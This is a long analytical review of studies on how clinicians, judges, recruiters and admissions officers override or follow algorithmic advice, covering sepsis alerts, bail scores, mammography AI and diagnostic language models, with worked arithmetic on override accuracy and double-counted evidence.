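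In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors then reviewed the charts and judged whether each override was appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29 to 100 percent overall. They approved at least 63 percent of overrides of allergy alerts, and between 0 and 95 percent for drug interactions. Reviewers within a study agreed closely with one another, but they were applying the same written criteria, which makes their agreement less reassuring. They judged only whether the reason for the override was acceptable. Only five of the studies looked at whether patients came to harm, and those reported more harm after inappropriate overrides.

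In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, clinicians accepted 40 percent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68 percent of those overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure and heart damage.

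Whether 68 percent is good depends on how many of the alerts were worth heeding. Suppose three doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 warn of a real danger.

| Doctor | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Real dangers heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every alert | 1,000 | 90% | 0 |
| Heeds 100 alerts at random | 900 | 90% | 10 |
| Heeds the right 100 alerts | 900 | 100% | 100 |

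The last two doctors have the same override rate, although one is useless at judging alerts and the other is perfect. The first two get 90 percent of their overrides right with no skill. To measure skill, a study has to compare the alerts that doctors overrode with the ones they accepted. If 68 percent of all the alerts in the Harvard practices were safe to ignore, the doctors could have scored just as well by overriding alerts at random.

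Many recorded overrides are not disagreements with the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The two most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33 percent) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27 percent). Doctors who did as they said were following the advice while keeping the drug. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* makes a similar point about doctors who click past an alert, which the software counts as an override, and later stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram.

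Some overrides reflect private information, and others look like fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process them. Clinicians were more likely to override a warning if the patient had taken the drug before, which is sensible when the patient tolerated it well. They also became more likely to override with each additional alert. Fatigue could explain this, but so could the software's practice of repeating warnings at every refill, because later alerts often concerned patients who were already doing well on the drug.

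Dismissing alerts can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, describes how a stream of false alerts can lead clinicians to dismiss true ones without noticing. A hospital that wants better overrides may therefore do more good by removing bad alerts than by urging doctors to follow them all.

### Sepsis warnings

The same arithmetic applies to newer models that predict a patient's risk. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 percent of which involved sepsis. Only 14.5 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, and 4 percent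 of its individual warnings were correct. A nurse who dismissed every warning would be right about 96 percent of them but would miss every case the model caught.

The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The lower figure is closer to what a clinician faces when deciding about one warning at a time. Accuracy also varies between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, using one result per hospital stay, and found that the second version outperformed the first on every measure.

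Some warnings may also come too late to add anything. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that one measure of the first version's performance fell from 87 to 53 percent when researchers used only data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had learned largely from clinicians' suspicions. Staff at one large hospital system acknowledged 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023. Many of the unacknowledged alerts may have concerned patients whom doctors were already treating, so the low figure is poor evidence that staff overrode alerts carelessly.

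The commentary contrasts Epic's model with one called TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Hospitals that used TREWS reported fewer deaths from sepsis. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a July 2026 review, the benefit may depend on clinicians confirming the alert quickly. But clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases fastest, and those patients may differ from the rest in other ways, so we can't conclude that slow or dismissive clinicians caused the other deaths.

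Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a good override by Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. His hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, realized that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, and refused to give it. A doctor raised her blood pressure with a drug instead.

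The catheter was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, a visible fact with an obvious consequence. Hart objected to the treatment rather than the prediction, and the woman may well have had sepsis. The mistake was to attach the same treatment to every warning. A study that scored him on whether she turned out to have sepsis would not have measured whether his override was right.

### Triage and mammography

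*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, a 2025 study at six hospitals, had triage nurses and a machine-learning model predict which emergency patients would be admitted. According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, the nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 85.4 percent. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it.

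That last result is more informative because the nurses had seen the patients, and any useful private information they had should have improved the combined prediction. The conclusion is weaker, though, because the nurses could answer only yes or no, which didn't show how sure they were. Also, doctors decide whom to admit, so a nurse who correctly saw that a patient was sicker than the doctor believed would have counted as wrong.

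Three emergency departments in one health system introduced a tool between 2021 and 2023 that recommends a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Nurses could still choose another level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24 to 35 percent, and that the typical visit became about 16 minutes shorter after adjustment for other changes. Some of the researchers work for Danaher, a medical technology company. The results suggest that the advice changed nurses' decisions, but they don't show whether the nurses who rejected it were right.

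Breast screening provides better data, because a biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, covers German radiologists who used an image-reading system from the early 2020s. The system labeled some scans normal. It could also show a warning when a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software had rated it suspicious.

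Among 260,739 women whose radiologists used the system, it labeled 154,891 scans normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of those for further review, which led them to call back 1,905 women for more tests. Twenty of these women had cancer that the software had missed, so there were roughly 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Whether these overrides are worthwhile depends on how a screening program weighs a missed tumor against weeks of needless worry.

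Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings about scans they had judged normal. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every five accepted, and dismissed the other 1,156. The dismissed group would include about as many cancers if the radiologists had chosen at random which warnings to dismiss, but very few if they were good at telling tumors from false alarms. Women who aren't called back don't get biopsies, so counting the missed cancers would require following those 1,156 women to see who developed cancer later.

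## Randomized trials in courts, companies and hospitals

Randomized trials are the most reliable way to test whether an algorithm's help improves decisions. They are less useful for judging overrides, because courts, companies and hospitals have nearly always left the final decision to a person in every arm.

### Bail advice in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in a randomized trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the defendant's scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

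The points-based score uses only age, criminal history and the current charge, but these judges had a good deal of other information. They always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defense lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the community, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the defendant's record.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial. Judges' decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it, so showing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. In most disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation.

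The advice changed who got cash bail more than it changed how many people got it. Judges set cash bail in about 25 percent of cases in both arms, and by coincidence 705 people in each arm received signature bonds. In a slightly earlier version of the data, Imai and colleagues found that 211 of the 705 people released without the advice were arrested again, compared with 202 of those released with it. The numbers who missed court were 218 without the advice and 221 with it.

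A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends (a miss) or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended without it (a false alarm). Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either error when judges saw the algorithm's advice. They also found no clear improvement in judges' choices about which recommendations to reject.

This is weak evidence that the advice was useless, because the trial was too small to detect a realistic benefit. If the advice changed 5.6 percent of decisions, and two thirds of those changes corrected an error while the rest created one, the error rate would fall by about 1.9 percentage points. A rough calculation from the counts of new arrests gives an actual fall of 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.7. Adjusting for defendants' records would make the estimate somewhat more precise, but probably not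 enough to detect a benefit of that size.

### The full trial

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases and similarly found that judges moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, for example, 45 percent got signature bonds when judges saw the score, compared with 58 percent when they didn't. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

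New arrests barely changed, at 27 percent of cases without the advice and 28 percent with it. Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court did so only slightly more often than people scored as low risk. That comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended. If judges kept the most dangerous high scorers in jail, the score would look less accurate than it was.

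The other explanation is that cash bail hardly affects behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way. If so, even a judge with perfect predictions could prevent very little misconduct by choosing between the two, but could still spare many defendants from having to find the money.

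The analysis of errors assumes that the score affected defendants only through the judge's decision. According to their report, however, defense lawyers could also see the printout, and some may have told their clients the score. This probably did not matter much, since defendants' behavior barely changed.

### Why the judges beat the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated bounds on how the score alone would have performed. They found the score would have produced substantially more false alarms than the judges, but the difference in misses was unclear.

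The reason is clearest in the arm without advice, where judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score would have recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it would have recommended a signature bond. About 30 percent of everyone released on a signature bond were arrested again. If the rate was the same among the 195, about 58 of them were arrested again and 137 were not.

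Following the score alone would have meant cash bail for all 195 people, including the 137 who didn't need it, and no cash bail for the other 89. Even if none of those 89 would have offended, this would have produced 48 more false alarms than the judges' decisions did. It would also have avoided 58 misses and added between 0 and 89, depending on how many of the 89 would have offended.

Which system is better depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues add the errors up as

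loss = share of misses + ℓ × share of false alarms,

where ℓ is the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. In the example, the most favorable case for the score is 58 fewer misses and 48 more false alarms, so the judges do better whenever ℓ is above 58/48, or about 1.2. After allowing for chance, the researchers put the real threshold at 1.78. Below that, the data could not determine which was better. They did not favor the score at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100.

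The researchers also gave Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024, the facts that go into the score and asked it whether to set cash bail. It too produced more false alarms than the judges, with no clear difference in misses. They didn't give it the police account or anything the lawyers said, so the result is little evidence of what a newer model could do with the whole file.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine judges' decisions with the risk scores. Their rule would show judges the algorithm's advice only when the scores for missing court dates and new arrests were fairly high and there was also a flag for risk of violence. Even this rule would lower the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

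### Comparing Dane County with the mid-Atlantic city

These results are compatible with those of Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, because the two studies used different kinds of cutoff. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. The Dane County study used the score's own cutoff, which would have meant cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, compared with the judges' 25 percent. A judge can be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants by risk and still make fewer errors if the algorithm's cutoff is too harsh.

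Counting errors this way also favors leniency. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, cash bail reduces expected errors only for defendants who are more likely than not to offend. Few defendants in Dane County seem to have been that risky. Of the 238 people for whom judges set cash bail without seeing the advice, 53 were arrested again, although jail or the threat of losing money may have prevented other arrests. A judge who never set cash bail would probably have made fewer errors than either the real judges or the score.

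Imai and colleagues similarly found from the early data that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless the harm from misconduct is high. They suggested that the same might be true of judges' decisions.

The decisions also differed, since Angelova and colleagues studied release and detention, while a Dane County defendant given cash bail could pay and go home. The mid-Atlantic city had built its points table from its own past cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere and may have fit Dane County poorly. Dane County judges also heard from lawyers, which gave them a better chance of learning something useful. The trial doesn't settle whether that made them better at ranking defendants, because that would require a same-rate comparison.

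### Harsher judges in Utah

A newer trial of the same score had almost the opposite pattern of disagreement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They had the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal history they chose to look up. They also received the score for a randomly chosen group of defendants.

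The table compares the two trials. All figures are percentages of the cases in that arm, and "release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane County, no advice | Dane County, advice | Utah, no advice | Utah, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommended release | 63.5 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 64.1 |
| Judge chose release | 74.8 | 74.4 | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| Judge harsher than the score | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
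| Judge more lenient than the score | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| All disagreements | 30.1 | 24.5 | 57.7 | 51.7 |

The score recommended release about equally often in both places, but judges in Utah released far fewer people. The advice raised judges' agreement with the score by about 6 percentage points in each trial, but in Utah it also made them more lenient overall.

The published rates of new arrests allow a rough estimate of whether that was an improvement. For every 1,000 defendants, judges with the advice released about 53 more people than judges without it. About 8 more released defendants were arrested again within two years, and about 45 more were not. Because the two arms were comparable, the advice led to roughly 8 more misses and 45 fewer false alarms. It therefore helped unless a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

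Judges in Utah seemed able to distinguish some riskier defendants from others with the same recommendation. In the arm without advice, among people the score recommended releasing, 14.0 percent of those given cash bail had a new arrest, compared with 9.8 percent of those whom judges released. Among people the score recommended against releasing, the rates were 23.1 and 17.4 percent. The judges may have learned something from the officer's statement, or used the criminal record to make finer distinctions than a yes-or-no recommendation allows. Cash bail could also have increased offending, for example by causing people to lose their jobs. Judges still set cash bail for about 80 percent of the people the score recommended releasing, and most of those people had no new arrest.

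Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to argue that courts are predicting the wrong thing. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, but not what cash bail would change. The researchers divide defendants into four types:

| Type | New arrest if released without cash bail? | New arrest with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
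| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A perfect risk score would be equally high for preventable and hopeless defendants, although cash bail helps only with the preventable ones. The analysis of errors in Dane County has the same limitation, because it counts cash bail for a hopeless defendant as a correct decision even though the bail prevents nothing. If only about 5 percent of defendants are preventable, as the Dane County report estimates, a large share of those "correct" decisions achieved very little.

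Nobody can observe which type a particular defendant is, because each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues estimate average results by comparing defendants with similar files who got different decisions. This assumes that the researchers have everything relevant that the judge saw. The assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts. There was no hearing, and the researchers obtained the officers' statements, so their data included most of what only the judge would otherwise have known.

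Whether advice improved decisions still depended on how much weight the researchers gave to the harms of cash bail, crime and needless harshness. As they gave more weight to the harm of cash bail, the results favored showing judges the score across more combinations of the other weights, as one would expect when the advice makes harsh judges more lenient.

### Job interviews by machine

The largest hiring trial tested an algorithm that gathers information instead of making predictions. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire after evaluating the interview and a standardized test.

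The recruitment company hires workers for large firms in the United States, according to the trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Henkel and Jabarian, 2025). Its human interviewers followed a structured script, so the trial did not compare the AI with casual conversation.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer, the opposite of what professional recruiters had predicted. According to the paper's summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), the number who started work rose by 18 percent and the number still there after 30 days rose by 17 percent, both measured among all applicants.

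The gain in retention comes almost entirely from hiring more people. If 18 percent more people started work and 17 percent more were still employed after a month, the chance that a new worker stayed for a month hardly changed. That is still encouraging, because a company that makes more offers might expect the additional workers to be worse. However, thirty days is a short time, and staying that long is weak evidence of how well someone does the job.

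Human recruiters seem to have made better use of interviews when an AI conducted them, possibly because the AI got applicants to reveal more. In Chicago Booth's account of the research, Jabarian says AI is better at picking up features of conversation that matter to the people making the decision. Recruiters made most final decisions from transcripts, according to the same account. Transcripts leave out the applicant's voice and manner, which may be a source of noise, and the trial can't easily separate the benefit of removing them from the benefit of better interviewing.

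Older studies comparing experts with formulas found that people were good at finding relevant facts but poor at combining them. In this trial, the AI collected the facts and people combined them, which produced better results than the all-human process. The trial did not test an algorithm that used the same transcripts to choose whom to hire, and it gave recruiters no recommendation to override. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel accordingly describe the AI as a technology for collecting information.

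### Candidates whom people would reject

To judge recruiters' rejections, an employer has to interview some of the people the recruiters would turn away. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, the economist Bo Cowgill uses a resume-screening experiment to study candidates whom the machine chose but human screeners would have rejected.

Suppose a machine would choose 200 applicants whom the screeners would reject. The employer interviews a random 100 of them, and 30 pass. The employer already has interview results for the applicants the screeners chose. If only 15 percent of those the machine rejected passed, replacing them with the machine's picks would produce more successful interviews. The trial doesn't need a group in which the machine makes every decision, because the 100 interviews provide the missing outcomes for applicants the screeners would reject.

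A fair test compares the machine's additional picks with applicants whom only the screeners chose, because the screeners' full list also includes strong applicants whom both would have interviewed. The result also depends on how the employer measures success. A machine trained on past interviews and judged by new ones could do well by predicting interviewers' tastes, as in the study by Li and colleagues. Job performance is a better test, but employers can observe it only for applicants who pass the interview and accept the offer.

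### Two scores for the same college applicant

College admissions officers do much the same job as recruiters. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of how much a score affects officers at a selective American university. The trial used 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle, and officers saw each one with a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's chance of admission.

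The researchers trained two gradient-boosted decision tree models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points across the whole sample. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. That increase could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores did not have consistently larger effects.

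Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions, but the result does not rule out a sizable relative effect. The university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. The usual margin of error includes an increase of about 1 percentage point, which would raise such an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

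Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but this doesn't mean officers were following the scores. The models used the university's past admission decisions to predict new ones, so the scores would match many new decisions even if nobody looked at the scores. A study that only counted how often officers agreed with the score would greatly overstate the score's influence.

The trial recorded both the scores and the decisions, but it can't show whether officers were right to give the scores so little weight, because the models were trained to predict admission rather than how well students would do. An officer who admitted someone with a low score was departing from the university's past decisions and may have had a good reason. The university also used the scores to help officers organize their reading and set no cutoff for admission, so strictly speaking, officers had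 no recommendation to override.

Ignoring an unreliable score can be a useful skill. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and others on a child welfare hotline, where workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomized trial of student advising at Georgia State University. Researchers there estimated that advisers had plausibly used information outside the algorithm to choose about two thirds of their interventions, but this doesn't show that they used the information well.

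### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether AI software could help radiologists read mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, the software's score for each scan helped determine whether one or two radiologists read it, and the radiologists could use the software's results.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The medical news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that, in interim results,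 AI had also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

The first two percentages can rise even if no fewer women develop cancer between screenings. The figures imply that screening found about 29 percent more cancers in the AI group. That increase alone would have raised the share caught from 73.8 to about 78 percent, roughly two thirds of the improvement. Finding more cancers early is usually good, but some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Fewer cancers between screenings would be stronger evidence of a benefit, but the trial's estimate of that reduction is uncertain.

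Even so, this is better evidence for combining people with an algorithm than the bail trials provide. Radiologists using the software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did less work. The trial can't show whether they did better than the software alone would have, because no group of women had their scans read only by software. The radiologists might have improved on the software's results by dismissing false alarms, or made them worse by dismissing real tumors it had flagged.

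The trial's follow-up could help answer that question because, unlike the German screening study, it tracked cancers that appeared between screenings. Matching those cancers to scans that the software had rated suspicious but radiologists had judged normal would reveal many of the harmful overrides. Counting the dismissed warnings that were not followed by cancer would show how many false alarms the radiologists had prevented.

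## Controlled experiments with radiologists, physicians and recruiters

Unlike the Swedish trial, an experiment with old scans can test the software alone, because no patient's care depends on the answers. Researchers can compare people alone, the software alone and the two together, check every answer against a reference diagnosis, and control what each participant sees.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The experiment randomly varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a deep-learning model from 2019 called CheXpert, used only the image, so the history gave the radiologists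 information the AI lacked.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. The other 68 read the same X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, which let the researchers measure how the predictions changed each radiologist's estimates. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists estimated the chance that each condition was present. The researchers counted a condition as present if their average estimate was above 50 percent.

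For the two main conditions in the study, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with a radiologist's estimates would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

Seeing the predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the history reduced their average error by 4 percent. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the five specialists had read the history too, and radiologists who read it would tend to agree with them even where it misled everyone. But the radiologists did know something the AI had missed, since among patients with similar AI predictions, they gave higher estimates to those who had the condition.

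The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero, and hurt when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists used it. They fitted a model of each final estimate:

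log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

Odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. "Own odds" come from the radiologist's estimate without the AI. "AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. An ideal reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to her own reading.

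The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgment. That error alone would reduce the AI's benefit but do no harm, because radiologists would still adjust their assessments in the right direction, but by too little.

The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both were based on the same X-ray and so partly repeated the same evidence.

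In an invented example, 1,000 patients have X-rays and 100 of them have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on 200 X-rays and knows that 40 percent of people with such a shadow are ill. She treats patients only if they are more likely than not to be ill, so without the AI she treats none of them. The AI detects the same shadow but is better at judging its texture. It gives 100 of these patients a 60 percent chance of being ill and the other 100 a 20 percent chance, and both figures are accurate.

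She should adopt the AI's figures, which already take the shadow into account. If she instead treats them as separate evidence, a 20 percent chance looks like a reason to worry, because it is twice the 10 percent rate among all patients. In odds, that is an increase from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying her own odds of 40/60 by 2.25 gives 90/60, so her estimate rises from 40 to 60 percent when it should have fallen to 20.

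| How she decides about the 200 patients | Patients treated | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Adopting the AI's figures | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Counting the shadow twice | 200 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Although the AI gave her accurate and useful information, she made 40 more errors than she would have made without it. Underweighting the AI limits the harm. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, her estimate for the lower-risk patients would rise only to about 46 percent, though it should fall.

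Radiologists made this kind of mistake when the AI gave a condition a 20 to 60 percent chance. On average they raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The researchers also used their model to sort the readings by the predicted effect of double counting. The AI's predictions made radiologists considerably more accurate in the 25 percent of readings where double counting was predicted to do no harm. Radiologists became less accurate in the 22 percent where it was predicted to move their estimates in the wrong direction, and slightly less accurate in the rest. Across all readings, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

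The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. A fear of lawsuits that made them willing only to raise their estimates could produce a similar pattern, but it would not explain these reductions.

### Giving each case to a radiologist or the AI

When seeing the AI's predictions helped radiologists, the AI alone usually did even better and took none of their time. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore simulated a rule that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction.

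The results are mainly for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that can be a sign of pneumonia. The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how the cost of a missed case compares with the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The rule with the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 per patient compared with using radiologists for every case.

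In practice the savings would probably be smaller. The simulation treats each condition separately, but a radiologist may still have to open an X-ray to check for a broken rib when the AI has handled another condition. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

The recommendation to keep radiologists and AI separate also depends on the mistakes radiologists currently make when using AI predictions. If they combined the predictions with their own knowledge correctly, the same rule for assigning cases would give them many more cases with predictions attached. Training is therefore worth trying before a hospital gives up on combining the two, but the experiment did not test whether it would work.

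### Which radiologists benefit

About 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Radiologists differ a lot in skill, as Chan and colleagues found with pneumonia, so the weakest might gain the most. This is hard to measure, because a radiologist who happens to do worse than usual without the AI will look both unskilled and greatly helped by it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reduced this problem by measuring each radiologist's skill on different patients from the ones used to measure the AI's effect. Across 15 findings, accuracy rose only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent with the AI. A radiologist's accuracy alone weakly predicted whether she gained from the AI. It predicted this better when Martin also considered calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches how often she is right.

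Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally accurate ones, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more, plausibly because they could better judge when they needed advice. But the calibration result was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration, so it is not yet a sound basis for deciding which radiologists get the AI.

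### Doctors with language models

A language model can explain its reasons and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to use than a bare probability. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

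The gap is partly due to how the researchers ran the test. They had refined their instructions to the model, while the doctors wrote their own instructions to it. The score also gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which favors a model that writes quickly and thoroughly over a doctor with an hour to finish. The model's result comes from only three attempts at six cases.

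Later experiments found larger benefits. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, had 58 doctors complete similar cases after training to use these models. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticized both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions before and after showing them an answer, with citations to medical sources, from Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model.

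The table gives scores in percent. They are medians in the first row and means in the others.

| Experiment | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Trial in Pakistan | 43 | 71 | about 83 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82 to 85 | 87 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71 | 83 | about 88 |

In every row, doctors with the model scored between doctors alone and the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between doctors with the model and the model alone could be due to chance, so the two may have performed equally well, but there was no sign that doctors with the model did better.

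Doctors in both groups of the Pakistani trial had received AI training, so the trial shows the benefit of giving trained doctors access to a model. It doesn't show whether the training itself helped, though the abstract presents the result as showing a need for AI education.

Everett and colleagues credit their result to the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in the 2024 trial, but doctors in that trial gained little from using it. Their explanation is plausible, but their doctors were also more used to such tools. About 39 percent used generative AI weekly, compared with 16 percent in the earlier trial.

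Their data also contain a version of the double-counting problem. When doctors answered first, the model had access to their answers before producing an assessment that was supposed to be independent. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's suggested diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model answered first. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation may be counting her own opinion twice.

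These trials used models that are now several generations old. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a newer OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced doctors on real emergency cases, using only the records those doctors had at the time. It also matched or outperformed GPT-4. Doctors need stronger reasons to override a more accurate model, so the older trials probably make overrides look more useful than they would be with current models.

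### Which answers doctors rejected

The dermatology experiment is especially useful for studying overrides because Chanda and colleagues recorded each doctor's answer before showing them the model's. The advice also contained the model's own errors, so the mix of good and bad advice was realistic for that model.

The doctors made 736 decisions. In 171 of them, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. The doctors switched to the model's answer in 110 of these cases and did not in the other 61. In another 48, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, and the doctors kept their own answer in 31. Across these two groups, the doctors rejected the model's answer 92 times and were right to do so in 31, or about a third.

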